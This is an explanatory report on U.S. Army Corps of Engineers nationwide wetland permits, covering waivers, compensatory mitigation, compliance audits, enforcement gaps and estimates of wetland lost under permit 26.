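The engineer has much less power to relax a permit. An engineer may waive a limit only where the permit's text allows it, and in the 2026 set only permits 13, 36 and 54 do. They cover bank stabilization, boat ramps and "living shorelines", which use plants and other natural materials against erosion. Permit 13 limits work along a bank to 500 feet. The engineer may waive that limit after finding in writing that the harm will be minimal, but a bulkhead, a kind of retaining wall, may never exceed 1,000 feet.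 An engineer cannot waive the half-acre limit on housing or shops.

### Replacing what the project destroys

Compensatory mitigation is wetland that someone restores, creates, improves or protects to make up for wetland that a permitted project destroys. The builder must first design the project to avoid and reduce damage on the site as far as practicable, and then compensate for the damage that remains.

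The 2026 conditions require any project that needs notice and destroys more than a tenth of an acre of wetland to provide at least one acre of compensation for each acre lost. The threshold for stream beds is three hundredths of an acre. The district engineer can waive the requirement in writing if another form of mitigation would do more good or the harm is already minimal. For smaller losses, the engineer decides case by case whether to require compensation.

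Builders can restore a site themselves, but the Army Corps prefers them to buy credits from a mitigation bank, which restores wetland in order to sell credits, or to pay into a programme that restores wetland with the fees. One-for-one compensation doesn't guarantee that the total area of wetland stays the same, because protecting or improving an existing marsh can count as compensation, and by the Army Corps' definitions neither adds area.

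The Army Corps ignores compensatory mitigation, such as restoring other wetlands, when it measures a project against a permit's size limit. A builder who destroys 0.6 acre and restores two acres still cannot use a permit with a half-acre limit. If a project is under the limit, however, the Corps counts mitigation when it decides whether the harm is minimal. A project that would otherwise fail this test can therefore pass by paying for restoration elsewhere. How much the test protects wetlands depends on whether the restored wetland functions as well as the one the builder filled.

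### After the work, and when the permit expires

A builder who has received a confirmation letter must send the Army Corps a signed certificate within 30 days of finishing the work or the required mitigation, whichever comes later. In it, the builder certifies that the work followed the permit and that any required mitigation is in place. So even when the Corps reviews a project in advance, the standard report on the finished work is the builder's own statement. The district separately judges whether a site the builder restored has met its ecological targets. Because the requirement is tied to the letter, users of non-reporting permits who never asked for one don't have to send a certificate, and it seems that a builder who went ahead after 45 days without a reply doesn't either.

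Builders who skip a required notice have no authorization, but they can sometimes obtain it later. Under the programme's regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), a district engineer may close an enforcement case by authorizing the work after the fact, if the work satisfies all the terms of a nationwide permit. The engineer is first to consider whether the violation was knowing or intentional and whether it calls for a penalty.

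Confirmation letters generally expire with the permit. Builders who have started by then, or have signed a contract to start, get one more year to finish. Such work under the previous set of permits, which expired on 14 March 2026, has until 14 March 2027. One commenter asked for a grace period of two to five years, and the Army Corps replied that one year had proved adequate since 1991. Anyone who misses the deadline must qualify under the new permits or apply for another kind of permit.

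General permits last at most five years, so the Army Corps must repeat its finding of minimal harm at each renewal, and opponents can challenge each new version in court. Expiry can also end a challenge that is already under way. The environmental groups sued over the 2021 version of permit 12 in May 2021, and the case was still open when the 2026 version replaced that permit. This made their claims moot, so they agreed to dismiss the suit in April 2026 and filed the new one three months later.

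### One road at three sizes

Suppose a county wants to build a road across a non-tidal wetland. Permit 14 covers roads, railways, trails, driveways and similar routes where they cross water. It allows a project to destroy up to half an acre in non-tidal waters and up to a third of an acre in tidal ones. The builder must give notice if the loss exceeds a tenth of an acre, or if any fill goes into a "special aquatic site", a class of valuable habitat that includes wetlands. Only permanent losses count towards these figures, so ground that the county fills during construction and then restores does not.

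If the road fills 0.05 acre, well below a tenth of an acre, the county must still give notice because it is filling a wetland. It sends the notice with a delineation and waits until it gets an answer or 45 days pass. The engineer may, but need not, require compensation. If the road instead crossed a stream and filled 0.05 acre of ordinary stream bed, with no wetland or other special site and no rare species or historic property nearby, the county could build without telling the Army Corps unless a regional condition required notice. A farmer building the same crossing as a farm road might not need a permit at all.

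A road that fills 0.3 acre also needs notice, and this time the county must explain how it will compensate for the loss or why it should not have to. Unless the engineer waives the requirement, the county must provide at least 0.3 acre of compensation, and the engineer normally has to approve the mitigation plan before work starts. If the engineer sends a confirmation letter, the county returns the signed certificate when the work is done. The same road would still qualify for permit 14 in a salt marsh, where the limit is a third of an acre.

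At 0.7 acre, the road is too big for permit 14. That permit has no waiver, and compensation cannot bring the road under the limit. The county can apply for an individual permit or look for a regional general permit with broader terms. In Virginia, for example, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *State Programmatic General Permit (SPGP)* (2026) has covered certain road projects in non-tidal waters since 24 August 2026, but the county would have to check whether its road qualifies.

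The builder can instead redesign the road, perhaps by narrowing it or putting part of it on a bridge, until the permanent loss falls to half an acre. The Army Corps counts on builders doing this, and argues that faster approval gives them a strong reason to do less damage. The total matters less if the 0.7 acre is split between two distant streams, say 0.35 acre at each, because each separate crossing counts as its own project under permit 14.

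### Three levels of checking cumulative harm

Any one of these roads does little damage. The harder part of the legal test is whether the combined damage from thousands of them is also small. The Army Corps says it assesses cumulative effects nationally, regionally, and when a district reviews a notice.

| Level | Who assesses, and when | Area | Information available |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | Headquarters, when it issues the permit | The United States and its territories | Forecasts of how often builders will use the permit, how many acres they will affect and how much compensation they will provide |
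| Regional | A division engineer, from a document that the district prepares, after headquarters has issued the permits | A state or an Army Corps district | The same kinds of forecast for the region |
| Single project | The district engineer, as notices arrive | A watershed, county or other area that the engineer chooses | The notice itself, past authorizations in the area and the staff's knowledge of local conditions |

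The national and regional assessments are mostly predictions, because the Army Corps makes them before anybody has used the new permit. The Corps considers actual projects only at the district level, where the engineer does not have to repeat the national analysis. The engineer need only put a brief statement on file that the project, with any mitigation, will do no more than minimal harm, individually and cumulatively.

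Districts are also supposed to watch how builders use each permit over time. If staff believe the harm in an area is close to becoming more than minimal, the district engineer can ask the division to restrict or withdraw the permit there, or can start requiring individual permits case by case. The 2026 notice gives no figure for when harm becomes more than minimal, and relies on staff who have worked in one area long enough to know what has happened to its wetlands.

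The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers records individual permit applications, required notices, voluntary requests and the projects it confirms under regional general permits, along with the losses it has authorized in writing and the compensation it has required. It does not record projects that went ahead unreported under a non-reporting permit, so a district has no count of them to check against the forecasts. According to the Congressional Research Service, environmental groups have long complained that the Corps does not adequately track the programme's effects.

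## Do permit holders comply, and who checks?

Most of the evidence on compliance with wetland permits concerns compensatory mitigation, and it comes from projects that already had a file at the Army Corps. Many of those files contain no proof that the builder completed the required wetland restoration, and until recently the Corps seldom inspected the sites. Nobody appears to have measured compliance among builders who used a non-reporting permit and never contacted the Corps.

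### What researchers have measured

A builder can break a permit by filling more ground than it allows, working in a forbidden season, destroying a marsh marked for protection in the plans, or failing to restore wetland elsewhere. Researchers have concentrated on restoration, probably because they can check it years later, when the original marsh may have been built over, using the location, acreage and deadline recorded for the replacement wetland.

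EPA's *Compensatory Mitigation Evaluations and Reports under CWA Section 404*, a bibliography, lists studies from more than twenty states. Washington State's Department of Ecology, for example, published a report on compliance in 2000 and another on success in 2002. A builder complies by digging the basin and planting what the plan requires, but the site succeeds only if it then works as a wetland. No title on the list mentions work that builders did without telling the Corps.

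The best-known national review is the National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), in which a committee of scientists and lawyers reviewed more than a decade of studies. *New Directions for Wetland Mitigation and Implications for the Nation's Waters* (Campbell, 2007) summarizes its findings on compliance. During the 1990s the Army Corps of Engineers required 178 acres of mitigation for every 100 acres that builders damaged, which would have more than made up for the losses if the projects succeeded. But nobody had data on how many projects builders had started or finished, or how many had produced a lasting wetland, so it was impossible to judge whether the country was meeting the federal goal, adopted in 1989, of "no net loss" of wetlands. In January 2002 the Corps replied, agreeing that "we must improve the success of mitigation".

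### Permit files around Galveston Bay

*Galveston Bay Wetland Mitigation Assessment and Local Government Capacity Building* (Gonzalez, Kinney and colleagues, 2014) compares general and individual permits directly. Its sample comes from the 7,052 permits that the Corps' Galveston district recorded in eight counties around Houston, Texas, between 1990 and 2012. The researchers obtained 123 complete files under the Freedom of Information Act, choosing 95 at random and 28 by a partly random method. Of these, 61 were nationwide permits and 62 were standard individual permits.

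The team compared each file with the permit's conditions. They also looked at aerial photographs to see whether construction had begun and whether any mitigation was visible, but they did not visit the sites. A permit counted as compliant if the file showed that the holder had met every condition on time, and the team gave holders the benefit of the doubt unless evidence was clearly missing. They found 51 of the 123 permits, or 41%, out of compliance. (The report's summary also gives a figure of 56%, which its own counts do not support.)

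| | Nationwide permits | Individual permits |
|---|---|---|
| Files examined | 61 | 62 |
| Out of compliance | 21 (34%) | 30 (48%) |
| Files that required compensatory mitigation | 28 | 41 |
| Out of compliance, among those | 15 (54%) | 24 (59%) |
| Out of compliance with the project built and the mitigation incomplete | 13 (46%) | 18 (44%) |
| Files that did not require compensatory mitigation | 33 | 21 |
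| Out of compliance, among those | 6 (18%) | 6 (29%) |

Nationwide permits did better overall, mainly because fewer of them required mitigation, the duty that builders most often failed to document. Where the Corps did require it, the failure rates were 54% and 59%, a difference that means little with 28 permits in one group and 41 in the other. So the individual review for a standard permit did not noticeably improve delivery of the mitigation. The review may still have been useful, since individual permits cover larger projects and it may have changed their design.

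In 44 of the 51 cases of noncompliance, the file lacked a required document, most often the monitoring reports that describe how a restored site is developing. Missing documents can hide other violations. The Corps often sets mitigation deadlines from the day construction starts, so without a notice of that day it cannot tell when the builder is late. Only six projects departed from their approved plans, and two of those destroyed wetlands that the builder had agreed to leave alone. Aerial photographs would miss many smaller departures, such as fill that extends a few metres too far.

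Jacob, DaVanon and colleagues (2015), in *Wetland Mitigation under the Clean Water Act in the Houston-Galveston Region*, reanalyzed the same data after removing 13 permits whose holders had never begun the work. Of the 110 permits that remained, 46% were out of compliance. Sixty-two of the 110 required compensation, totaling 1,306 acres and bank credits, of which the files documented 236, or 18%.

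That 18% makes the problem look more common than it was, because two very large projects account for 88% of the shortfall. Without them, the documented share rises to about 63%. Among the remaining projects, size was a poor guide to compliance. Projects that filled less than a tenth of an acre documented 81% of what was required, while those that filled between a tenth of an acre and one acre documented only 7%, though there were just 16 projects in the larger group.

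Some builders probably completed their mitigation without documenting it. When Jacob and colleagues asked about six of the delinquent permits, several holders said they had finished the mitigation, but the team could confirm few of these answers. The team knew firsthand that one project, in a state park, was complete. The true completion rate is therefore likely higher than the files show, by an unknown amount.

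Builders who paid a mitigation bank left better records. Ten permits relied on banks alone, and their files contained records of 82% of the required credits. A builder who buys credits only has to keep a receipt, while one who restores a marsh has to maintain it and report on it for years.

### Monitoring reports and inspections

The Corps checks mitigation mainly by reading the monitoring reports that builders send in or by visiting the site. *Wetlands Protection* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how often the Corps did either. GAO audits federal agencies for Congress, and it had already criticized the Corps in 1988 and 1993 for putting issuing permits ahead of checking compliance with them.

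For its 2005 audit, GAO chose seven of the Corps' 38 districts, which accounted for over two-thirds of the mitigation that individual permits required in 2003. It read 152 files for individual permits from fiscal year 2000 whose holders had to do the mitigation themselves. Permit holders had therefore had several years to send a report, and inspectors had had several years to visit. GAO also read the files of 85 mitigation banks and 12 fee programmes.

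| Who does the mitigation | Files | Files that required monitoring reports | Files with at least one required report | Files showing an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 152 | 89 | 21 (24%) | 23 (15%) |
| A mitigation bank | 85 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 31 (36%) |
| A fee programme | 12 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 5 (42%) |

Even the low figures for builders may be too high, because districts could not find some of the files that GAO requested. Jacksonville could not produce complete files for 13 of the 55 permits in its sample.

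Results varied greatly between districts. In New Orleans, GAO found no reports for the 19 permits that required them, and no sign of an inspection in the 26 files it read. Wilmington, in North Carolina, had inspected 10 of 21 sites. In one Florida case, the Corps let a developer fill more than 430 acres of wetland for a golf community, on condition that it improve over 1,000 acres, create 13 more and report every year for five years. The file contained no report and no record of a visit.

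District officials blamed limited resources and contradictory instructions. The Corps' 1999 operating procedures described mitigation inspections as "essential" but ranked them as low priority, to be done only after a district met its targets for issuing permits. Officials also told GAO that headquarters had once warned them that spending too much on low-priority work would lead to budget cuts. Under the same procedures, every permit holder had to certify its own compliance, and districts were not to spend money on looking for violations as a separate activity. So even for individual permits, where officials reviewed projects closely in advance, the Corps mostly relied on permit holders' own reports of compliance.

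GAO's file review left out general permits, which cover most projects, so the audit shows how the Corps supervised the projects it considered most harmful. The Corps probably supervised smaller projects no more closely, but GAO did not test this.

The Army accepted GAO's findings and all three of its recommendations. It said the Corps had already recognized that its 1999 procedures dealt poorly with mitigation and enforcement, and was rewriting them. It also promised a guidance letter on monitoring, which the Corps issued in 2008. It pointed to 2003 performance measures that set the level of oversight expected of each district, which the Corps would track in 2006.

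The Corps requires districts to inspect 5% to 10% of permits a year, according to Jacob and colleagues. The Galveston district met its target, with evidence of an inspection in 12 of the 123 files, but its database listed a compliance inspection for every permit in the sample. Gonzalez and colleagues found no unprofessional conduct and thought the office had too much work for its resources.

The Corps' inspectors found problems at three of the ten sites they visited where work had taken place, or 30%, somewhat less than the 46% that the files showed for the whole sample. Builders who did the work but neglected the paperwork may account for part of the difference, but ten sites are too few to be sure. Inspectors may also have visited some sites before all the obligations there fell due.

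### What the 2026 audit found

Oversight of mitigation has since improved, at least in Jacksonville, Omaha and St. Paul, the three districts that GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2026) examined. GAO read 85 files, covering 28 banks, 27 fee-programme sites and 30 projects in which builders did their own mitigation under individual permits. Every permit now required monitoring reports. In Omaha and St. Paul, nearly all the builders' files contained at least one report. All or nearly all of the established banks in the three districts had been inspected.

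St. Paul's progress is the clearest. In the 2005 audit, only one of its 31 builders' files showed an inspection. In 2026, nearly all of its nine did, which GAO defines as at least 76%. GAO generally avoids direct comparisons with its earlier results because it selected the files differently, and it warns that the three districts do not represent the other 35. But the selection alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

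Around 2023 St. Paul also set up a team to check its 135 banks and fee-programme sites for missing reports and overdue inspections. Officials said that about 75% of the sites still under active monitoring were mostly or fully compliant. Professional restorers run these sites and know that the Corps is watching, so builders who treat mitigation as a side obligation may well do worse.

Jacksonville oversees more mitigation by builders than any other district. It receives hundreds of monitoring reports a year, and its officials told GAO that they could not verify that they had received them all. They choose which sites to inspect based on risk, considering earlier reports and past violations. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but unless somebody notices a missing report, a site whose owner sends nothing can look the same as a site with no problems.

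The audit also found that Corps headquarters does not track when builders start or finish mitigation, and that Corps rules do not require builders to report when a mitigation project begins. By March 2026 the Corps had fully carried out only one of GAO's three recommendations from 2005, a review of its agreements with banks and fee programmes. GAO did not consider the other two met, which called for clearer instructions on overseeing mitigation and for goals on how many reports to review and sites to inspect. The Army agreed with a new recommendation to give districts better guidance on mitigation plans, including how much money builders and banks must set aside in case a project fails. The audit gives no staffing figures and no national totals for inspections or penalties, so it cannot show whether the improvement extends across the Corps or how much it cost.

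The review of builders' own projects again excluded general permits. Better supervision of mitigation banks should still help with these permits, because builders who use nationwide permits can buy credits from the same banks.

### How violations come to light

Inspecting permitted sites does little to uncover people who filled a wetland without a permit. *EPA Needs a Better Strategy to Identify Violations of Section 404* (2009), by EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined how the government finds them. The office interviewed officials in six EPA regions and eight Corps districts, and asked all ten EPA regions for information.

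EPA and the Corps share enforcement under a 1989 agreement. The Corps handles every permit violation and most cases of work without a permit. EPA leads on flagrant and repeat violators who had no permit, and on other cases it asks for or the Corps thinks deserve an EPA penalty.

Neither agency did much to look for violations itself. The inspector general called EPA's approach "passive" and "reactive" because every region it interviewed relied mainly on complaints, tips and referrals. In EPA's New England region, between fiscal years 2004 and 2008, citizens reported 59% of violations, other government bodies reported 28%, and EPA's own staff found 3%. The source of the rest was unknown. In the south-eastern region, the Corps referred 86% of the violations that EPA pursued. In the region covering the northern plains and Rocky Mountains, the Corps referred every case that led to enforcement.

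The Corps in turn relied on citizens' complaints to find violations. These were the main source in six of the eight districts and a major source in the other two. When Corps staff found a violation themselves, they usually came across it by chance while checking a permitted site.

Complaints cost little and can lead officials to serious damage, but they come only from people who happen to see the work, recognize the ground as wetland and know that filling it may be illegal. A fill beside a busy road is more likely to prompt a call than one at the back of a large private property. Under a non-reporting permit, neighbours also have no public record to show them whether the work is lawful.

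Some offices had found better methods. EPA staff in five regions spotted illegal fills while checking whether muddy runoff from building sites was polluting nearby streams. Two of the cases that the Kansas City regional office pursued in 2008 began this way. The Philadelphia office used volunteer pilots from the Civil Air Patrol to look for violations from the air.

States also had information that the federal agencies missed. Michigan, one of two states that run the wetland permit programme themselves, reported 2,236 violations of its equivalent laws over three years. Maryland, New Hampshire and Maine published the names of violators, but none of the EPA regional staff interviewed said they used these lists. In 2009 the Corps' Green Bay office looked into a possible violation in Wisconsin and learned only by asking the state that Wisconsin had already acted against the same party in 2005.

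The inspector general recommended that EPA write an enforcement strategy for wetlands and revise its 1989 agreement with the Corps. EPA agreed to write the strategy and thought this might make the revision unnecessary, but the inspector general kept the second recommendation.

### Negotiation, penalties and late permits

When the Corps finds a violation, it usually starts by talking to the builder. The seven districts in GAO's 2005 audit took no enforcement action against permit holders in fiscal year 2003. Officials told GAO that builders generally agreed to correct violations, and that referring a case to the Justice Department could occupy staff for months. Fines also go to the US Treasury, so they don't pay for restoring wetlands.

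These are practical reasons, but negotiation alone gives a builder little reason to act before the Corps calls if the worst likely result of ignoring a duty is a request to perform it later. Most builders in the 2005 sample had no inspection on file. Negotiation could also change what the builder had to do. Officials in one district said a violator might make amends by helping an environmental group improve a wetland or by producing a travelling exhibit to teach schoolchildren about wetlands.

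The Corps sometimes left itself without the legal power to require mitigation. GAO found permits that did not specify what mitigation the builder had to do, or by when, so officials could not enforce it. In Minnesota, 21 mitigation banks had no formal agreement with the Corps, so nothing set out the penalties if a bank failed to restore its site.

The Corps can now fine a builder up to $68,446 a day for each violation, according to GAO's 2026 audit. It can also order the builder to comply, claim a bond the builder has posted, or refer the case for prosecution. But the districts told GAO that they negotiate first.

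The Corps has more power over mitigation banks, because it can stop them selling credits. In July 2016 inspectors found invasive plants spreading at a Florida bank, and the Corps suspended its sales. The owner produced a plan and began clearing the plants, and in December the Corps lifted the suspension after a second inspection. In 2021, the prospect of a suspension made another bank put up missing signs and boundary posts.

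A builder responsible for its own mitigation is harder to pressure, since it may already have finished its road or shopping centre. In the Galveston sample, 31 of the 39 non-compliant permits that required mitigation were for finished projects with incomplete mitigation. Suspending the permit at that stage would not stop any construction. The Corps could avoid this problem by requiring a bond, or proof of mitigation, before construction begins.

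Builders who never sought permission may still receive it after the fact. This saves everyone time on minor violations, but a builder who skips a required notice may end up with the same permission as one who filed.

The main safeguard against abuse is a record of past violators. Without one, an official might treat somebody's third offence as an honest first mistake. In the 1989 agreement, the Corps and EPA committed to starting a computerized list of people who had received late permits or faced enforcement. Twenty years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that EPA still lacked the tools to identify repeat violators.

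### Why the Corps cannot inspect unreported work

An inspector needs to know where the site is, who is responsible and what the permit allowed. An application for an individual permit provides all of this before work starts, and a pre-construction notification provides most of it more briefly. The district can then visit a random sample of sites, or those that look riskiest, and compare them with the documents. A non-reporting permit doesn't give the district a list of sites to choose from.

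Suppose a county fills 0.05 acre of an ordinary stream bed for a road crossing without telling the Corps, as permit 14 allows. An inspector driving past could not tell whether the crossing was a lawful use of the permit, an exempt farm road, fill in a stream that federal law does not protect, or a violation. To find out, the inspector would have to trace the owner, work out where the stream bed used to lie, measure the fill, and check whether a rare species or historic property meant that the builder had to notify the Corps. This would all happen after the damage, and in most cases it would probably show that the builder had done nothing wrong.

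Without the list, the Corps also can't estimate how often builders break the rules. If a district has 1,000 permits on record, it can inspect 50 at random and roughly estimate the failure rate for the rest. If it instead receives 50 complaints about unreported work and finds 20 violations, it can't estimate an overall rate, because it doesn't know whether the other users number 100 or 10,000, or how many of them complied.

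The Galveston results don't show how often unreported projects comply either, because every nationwide permit in that sample had a file. Unreported projects might comply more often, because they are small and many carry no duty to restore wetland elsewhere, which leaves fewer conditions to break. Among the nationwide permits in the sample, 18% of those that required no mitigation were out of compliance, compared with 54% of those that did. But unreported projects might also comply less often. A builder who writes to the Corps is probably more aware of the conditions than one who doesn't, and no official will correct a builder who wrongly assumes that a project is small enough to need no notice.

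Outside researchers face a similar obstacle. Gonzalez and colleagues could get files, but only six to ten about every two weeks, at around $30 each. An unreported project has no file to request. The Corps' inspection target is also a percentage of the permits it has on record, so a district could meet it every year without visiting any unreported sites.

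## How much wetland has been lost under general permits?

Nobody has a complete count, because builders do not have to report many of the projects that general permits cover, so the Army Corps of Engineers' records give only a minimum. In 1997, projects under general permits affected 21,409 acres of wetlands and other waters, while projects that officials had reviewed one at a time affected 15,989, according to the Corps' *Proposal To Issue and Modify Nationwide Permits* (1998). Congress reserved general permits for work that does minimal harm, yet they accounted for more than half of the recorded acreage. Builders used general permits about 63,000 times a year in the late 1990s, according to *Nationwide Permits for Wetlands Projects* (Copeland 2005), a Congressional Research Service report.

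On paper, compensatory mitigation more than made up for this. In 1997 the Corps required 24,819 acres of mitigation for general permits, or 1.16 acres for every acre affected, and 1.79 acres per acre for other permits. Even a modest shortfall under general permits would have caused a net loss, because builders had to deliver 86% of the required acreage to break even, compared with 56% under the other permits. In the Galveston sample, excluding two very large projects, the files documented about 63% of the required acreage. If that rate had held nationally, general permits would have caused a net loss of about 5,800 acres in 1997, but one Texas district cannot represent the whole country.

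### The rise and end of permit 26

Permit 26 caused much of this damage. Copeland cites an Army official's 1997 statement that it accounted for 75% of the environmental impact of all nationwide permits. Its forerunner, also a nationwide permit, dates from 1977, when the Corps extended its programme to headwaters and isolated waters, which builders had until then filled without a Section 404 permit. Headwaters are streams with an average flow below five cubic feet per second, and the lakes and wetlands along them. Isolated waters have no surface link to a larger river system. The 1977 permit let builders fill as much of these waters as they liked without telling anyone, so the Corps did not review every project.

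| Year the Corps issued the terms | Largest loss allowed per project | Notice required above |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | No limit | Never required |
| 1984 | 10 acres | 1 acre |
| 1996 | 3 acres | A third of an acre |
| 2000 (replacement permits) | Mostly half an acre | Mostly a tenth of an acre |

Unlike most nationwide permits, permit 26 covered a type of place rather than a type of work, so a builder could use it for houses, shops, roads or a mine. In the last eight months of 1997, housing made up about 24% of its uses and transport 19%. Developers valued this breadth, but environmental groups argued that it made the permit illegal, because the Clean Water Act limits each general permit to activities that are similar in nature.

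For years, critics lacked the figures to support their argument. According to *Nationwide Permits*, an article based on case studies in Colorado and California, the Corps' reviews left permit 26 virtually unchanged, partly because there was too little information to show that it caused significant losses. Builders could fill up to an acre without reporting it, so the Corps never received much of that information.

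The Corps changed its position when the permit came up for renewal in 1996. It asked the public to choose between the old limits and two stricter sets. About 70% of the more than 400 letters on the question supported the old limits, but the Army Corps of Engineers (1996) chose the strictest. It accepted that headwater and isolated wetlands often matter as much as other wetlands for water quality, flood control and wildlife, and that it had to reduce the permit's cumulative harm. It also capped damage to stream beds at 500 feet, required builders to report smaller fills within 30 days of finishing them, and renewed the permit for only two years while it wrote replacements.

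Abolishing permit 26 at once would have overwhelmed the Corps. In fiscal year 1996, the Corps evaluated 5,040 individual permits. It also confirmed about 14,000 uses of permit 26, and its districts estimated that another 20,000 went unreported. Reviewing all of these individually would have multiplied the individual-permit workload about sevenfold. The Corps argued that this would also take staff away from enforcement.

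The Army Corps of Engineers took more than three years to replace the old permit. Its first proposal drew about 10,000 comments, roughly 8,000 of them form letters and postcards, and the Corps postponed the old permit's expiry several times. The Corps's *Final Notice of Issuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2000) replaced it with five new permits and six modified ones, each for a particular kind of work. Environmental groups objected that the new permits expanded the types of wetland that builders could fill, and an association of home builders sued on the day the Corps published them.

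In its *Proposal To Issue and Modify Nationwide Permits* (1999), the Army Corps of Engineers responded to a commenter who wanted broad permits with specific limits and no duty to report. The Corps replied that it could drop the notice requirement and still be sure every project would do minimal harm only if it set the acreage limit at "an extremely low level". That limit would push many minor projects into individual review. Any general authorization involves the same trade-off, because notice becomes harder to do without as the activities covered get larger.

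### The Environmental Working Group's count

The most detailed public analysis of permit 26 came from the Environmental Working Group (EWG), a Washington advocacy group. In August 1996 it urged the Corps not to renew the permit and published its analysis of records it had obtained from the Corps' database under the Freedom of Information Act. The records covered 27 of the Corps' 38 districts from 1988 to mid-1996 and contained 136,908 uses of nationwide permits.

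In 1995 the database recorded 9,462 uses of permit 26, about a third of all nationwide permit uses in it. EWG estimated that they affected 7,432 acres, or 48% of the total for nationwide permits that year. Projects affecting more than one acre made up 17.8% of the uses but 64.3% of the acreage. Those affecting between 3 and 10 acres made up only 6.6% of the uses but 40.5% of the acreage.

Only 17% of the records for the whole period gave a valid acreage, and even in 1995 the share was only 30%. The Corps had built the database mainly to track staff workload, and officials often left the acreage out. EWG filled the blanks with averages. If a county had enough complete records for one permit in one year (more than 50, for instance), EWG applied their average acreage to the incomplete records. Otherwise it fell back on the county's average for the whole period, then the state's, and finally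 the national average for that permit. This raised the total from 16,464 documented acres to an estimated 81,981, so about four-fifths of the estimate is inferred.

The method works if officials left acreage out at random. If they recorded it more often for big projects, the averages are too high. In Maryland, only 59 of 1,428 uses of the permit for maintaining existing structures had a recorded acreage, and nobody can tell from the database whether those 59 were typical. EWG also treated entries of zero acres as blanks, although some of those projects may have affected almost nothing.

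Another 23,486 records did not identify which nationwide permit the builder had used. Only 373 of them gave an acreage, and those averaged nearly 0.9 acres. At that average, all 23,486 would total more than 20,000 acres, about a quarter of EWG's total.

EWG listed these weaknesses but still thought its total was too low, for good reasons. The data left out 11 districts, including New Orleans and Anchorage, which contain very large areas of wetland. Many districts had entered few of their older permits, and the database could not include projects the Corps never heard about.

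Using figures from its districts, the Corps counted 13,837 uses of permit 26 in fiscal year 1995, affecting 5,020 acres. That is more uses but fewer acres than in EWG's figures, and the average of 0.36 acres per use is less than half of EWG's 0.79. The difference suggests that EWG's averages were too high, although the districts' figures may also have had gaps. Affected acres are not always lost, either. EWG's total for all nationwide permits includes about 3,400 acres under a permit for restoring wetlands, much of which probably improved.

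Neither count includes the unreported projects. The Corps estimated that builders used permit 26 about 26,000 times a year, nearly three times the number in EWG's records. EWG calculated that the permit affected as many as 20,000 acres a year if the missing projects resembled the recorded ones. The missing projects were probably smaller, because builders had to give notice of any fill above one acre, and the recorded projects included the 3-to-10-acre fills that did much of the damage.

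EWG's size figures imply that a use of one acre or less affected about a third of an acre on average. If all the missing projects were that size, the yearly total would fall to about 13,000 acres. Using the Corps' lower average and adding the 20,000 unreported uses that its districts estimated for 1996 gives about 8,000 acres.

| Estimate for permit 26 in the mid-1990s | Uses a year | Acres affected a year |
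|---|---|---|
| Army Corps, recorded uses | 13,837 | 5,020 |
| EWG, recorded uses in 27 districts | 9,462 | 7,432 |
| EWG, if the missing uses resembled the recorded ones | 26,000 | About 20,000 |
| EWG's figures, if the missing uses were all an acre or less | 26,000 | About 13,000 |
| Army Corps' figures, with small unreported uses added | About 34,000 | About 8,000 |

The two corrected estimates are rough because some of EWG's missing projects were in the 11 absent districts and may have been large, and some builders may have filled more than an acre without giving the required notice. Even so, both estimates suggest that the records they draw on omitted around two-fifths of the acreage affected under permit 26.

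### Why location matters

The Corps objected to judging permit 26 by a national total, arguing in 1996 that the harm depends on what happens in each watershed, the area that drains into one river or lake. The objection has merit, since losing a hundred acres along one creek may do more harm than losing a thousand spread over fifty states. But the losses were uneven. EWG confirmed more than 100 affected acres under permit 26 in each of 16 counties.

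Eric Stein and Richard Ambrose studied the question at the Corps' preferred scale, the watershed, using that of the Santa Margarita River in southern California. They compared each project site before and after the Corps issued its permit, looking at features such as habitat for endangered species and the continuity of habitat along the river. They concluded that the programme had reduced the damage from individual projects but had failed to minimize cumulative harm. Projects had encroached on the floodplain and disrupted the corridors that link habitats in the upper and lower watershed.

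In that watershed, nationwide permits accounted for 21% of the affected area but 55% of the area with substantial damage, according to a summary in *A spatial-temporal analysis of section 404 wetland permitting in Texas and Florida* (Brody, Davis and colleagues, 2008). An affected acre was therefore more likely to be seriously damaged under a nationwide permit than under another permit. The underlying study covers one watershed and dates from the 1990s, when permit 26 was still in use, so the ratio may be different today. Still, it suggests that acreage alone can understate the harm from general permits.

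Damage can also spread beyond the filled area. Brody and colleagues cite a remote-sensing study of coastal North Carolina that found fragmented habitat in 80% of the areas next to permitted sites. An official who reviews a single project may never see this harm.

In their own paper, Brody and colleagues mainly study where permits cluster. They mapped 38,603 permits that the Corps issued between 1991 and 2003 across 85 watersheds in Florida and coastal Texas. Nationwide permits made up 56% of them, and other general permits another 22%. (The paper's text gives the share of nationwide permits as about 60%, which matches its figure for Florida alone.) In Texas, 78% of the permits were outside urban areas, a sign of scattered development, while 57% of Florida's were inside them. In both states, nationwide permits made up about 72% of the permits affecting palustrine wetlands, which are mostly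 freshwater marshes and swamps.

The map by Brody and colleagues counts permits rather than acres, so a boat ramp and a housing estate each appear as one point. They could not work out the total acreage, and they had to drop 7,294 permits, about one in six, because the Corps' records did not locate them properly. They read the pattern as evidence that small residential projects were wearing away freshwater wetlands piece by piece. The map makes this plausible, but it can't show how much wetland was lost.

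*The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' Regulatory Program* (Flynn, 2023), a dissertation by a Corps project manager, uses newer permit data from the agency's coastal districts, covering 2012 to 2022. In California, 98% of bank-hardening projects went through streamlined permits, although such work runs against the state's guidance on rising seas. Each hardened bank may be short, but together they can fix a long stretch of shore in place. Flynn also found that the odds of the Corps requiring compensatory mitigation were about a quarter as high for damage in ocean and tidal waters as for damage in fresh water, after allowing for differences between the projects.

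### Permits and flooding

Wetlands store rainwater and release it slowly, so if many small fills add up, rivers downstream should rise. Another dissertation, *Section 404 Permitting in Coastal Texas from 1996* (Highfield 2008), tested this in 47 river basins with stream gauges. It compared the permits in each basin between 1996 and 2003 with the average and peak flow of its streams, allowing for other influences on streamflow.

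Permits raised both measures. Each permit had a tiny effect, but the effects accumulated. Individual permits, which cover the largest projects, had the largest effect per permit, followed by letters of permission (a shorter form of individual approval), nationwide permits and other general permits. One would expect this order if permits measure lost wetland. It also partly supports the Corps's approach, since its categories seem to sort projects by the harm they do. But builders use general permits far more often, so a small effect per permit can still produce a large total.

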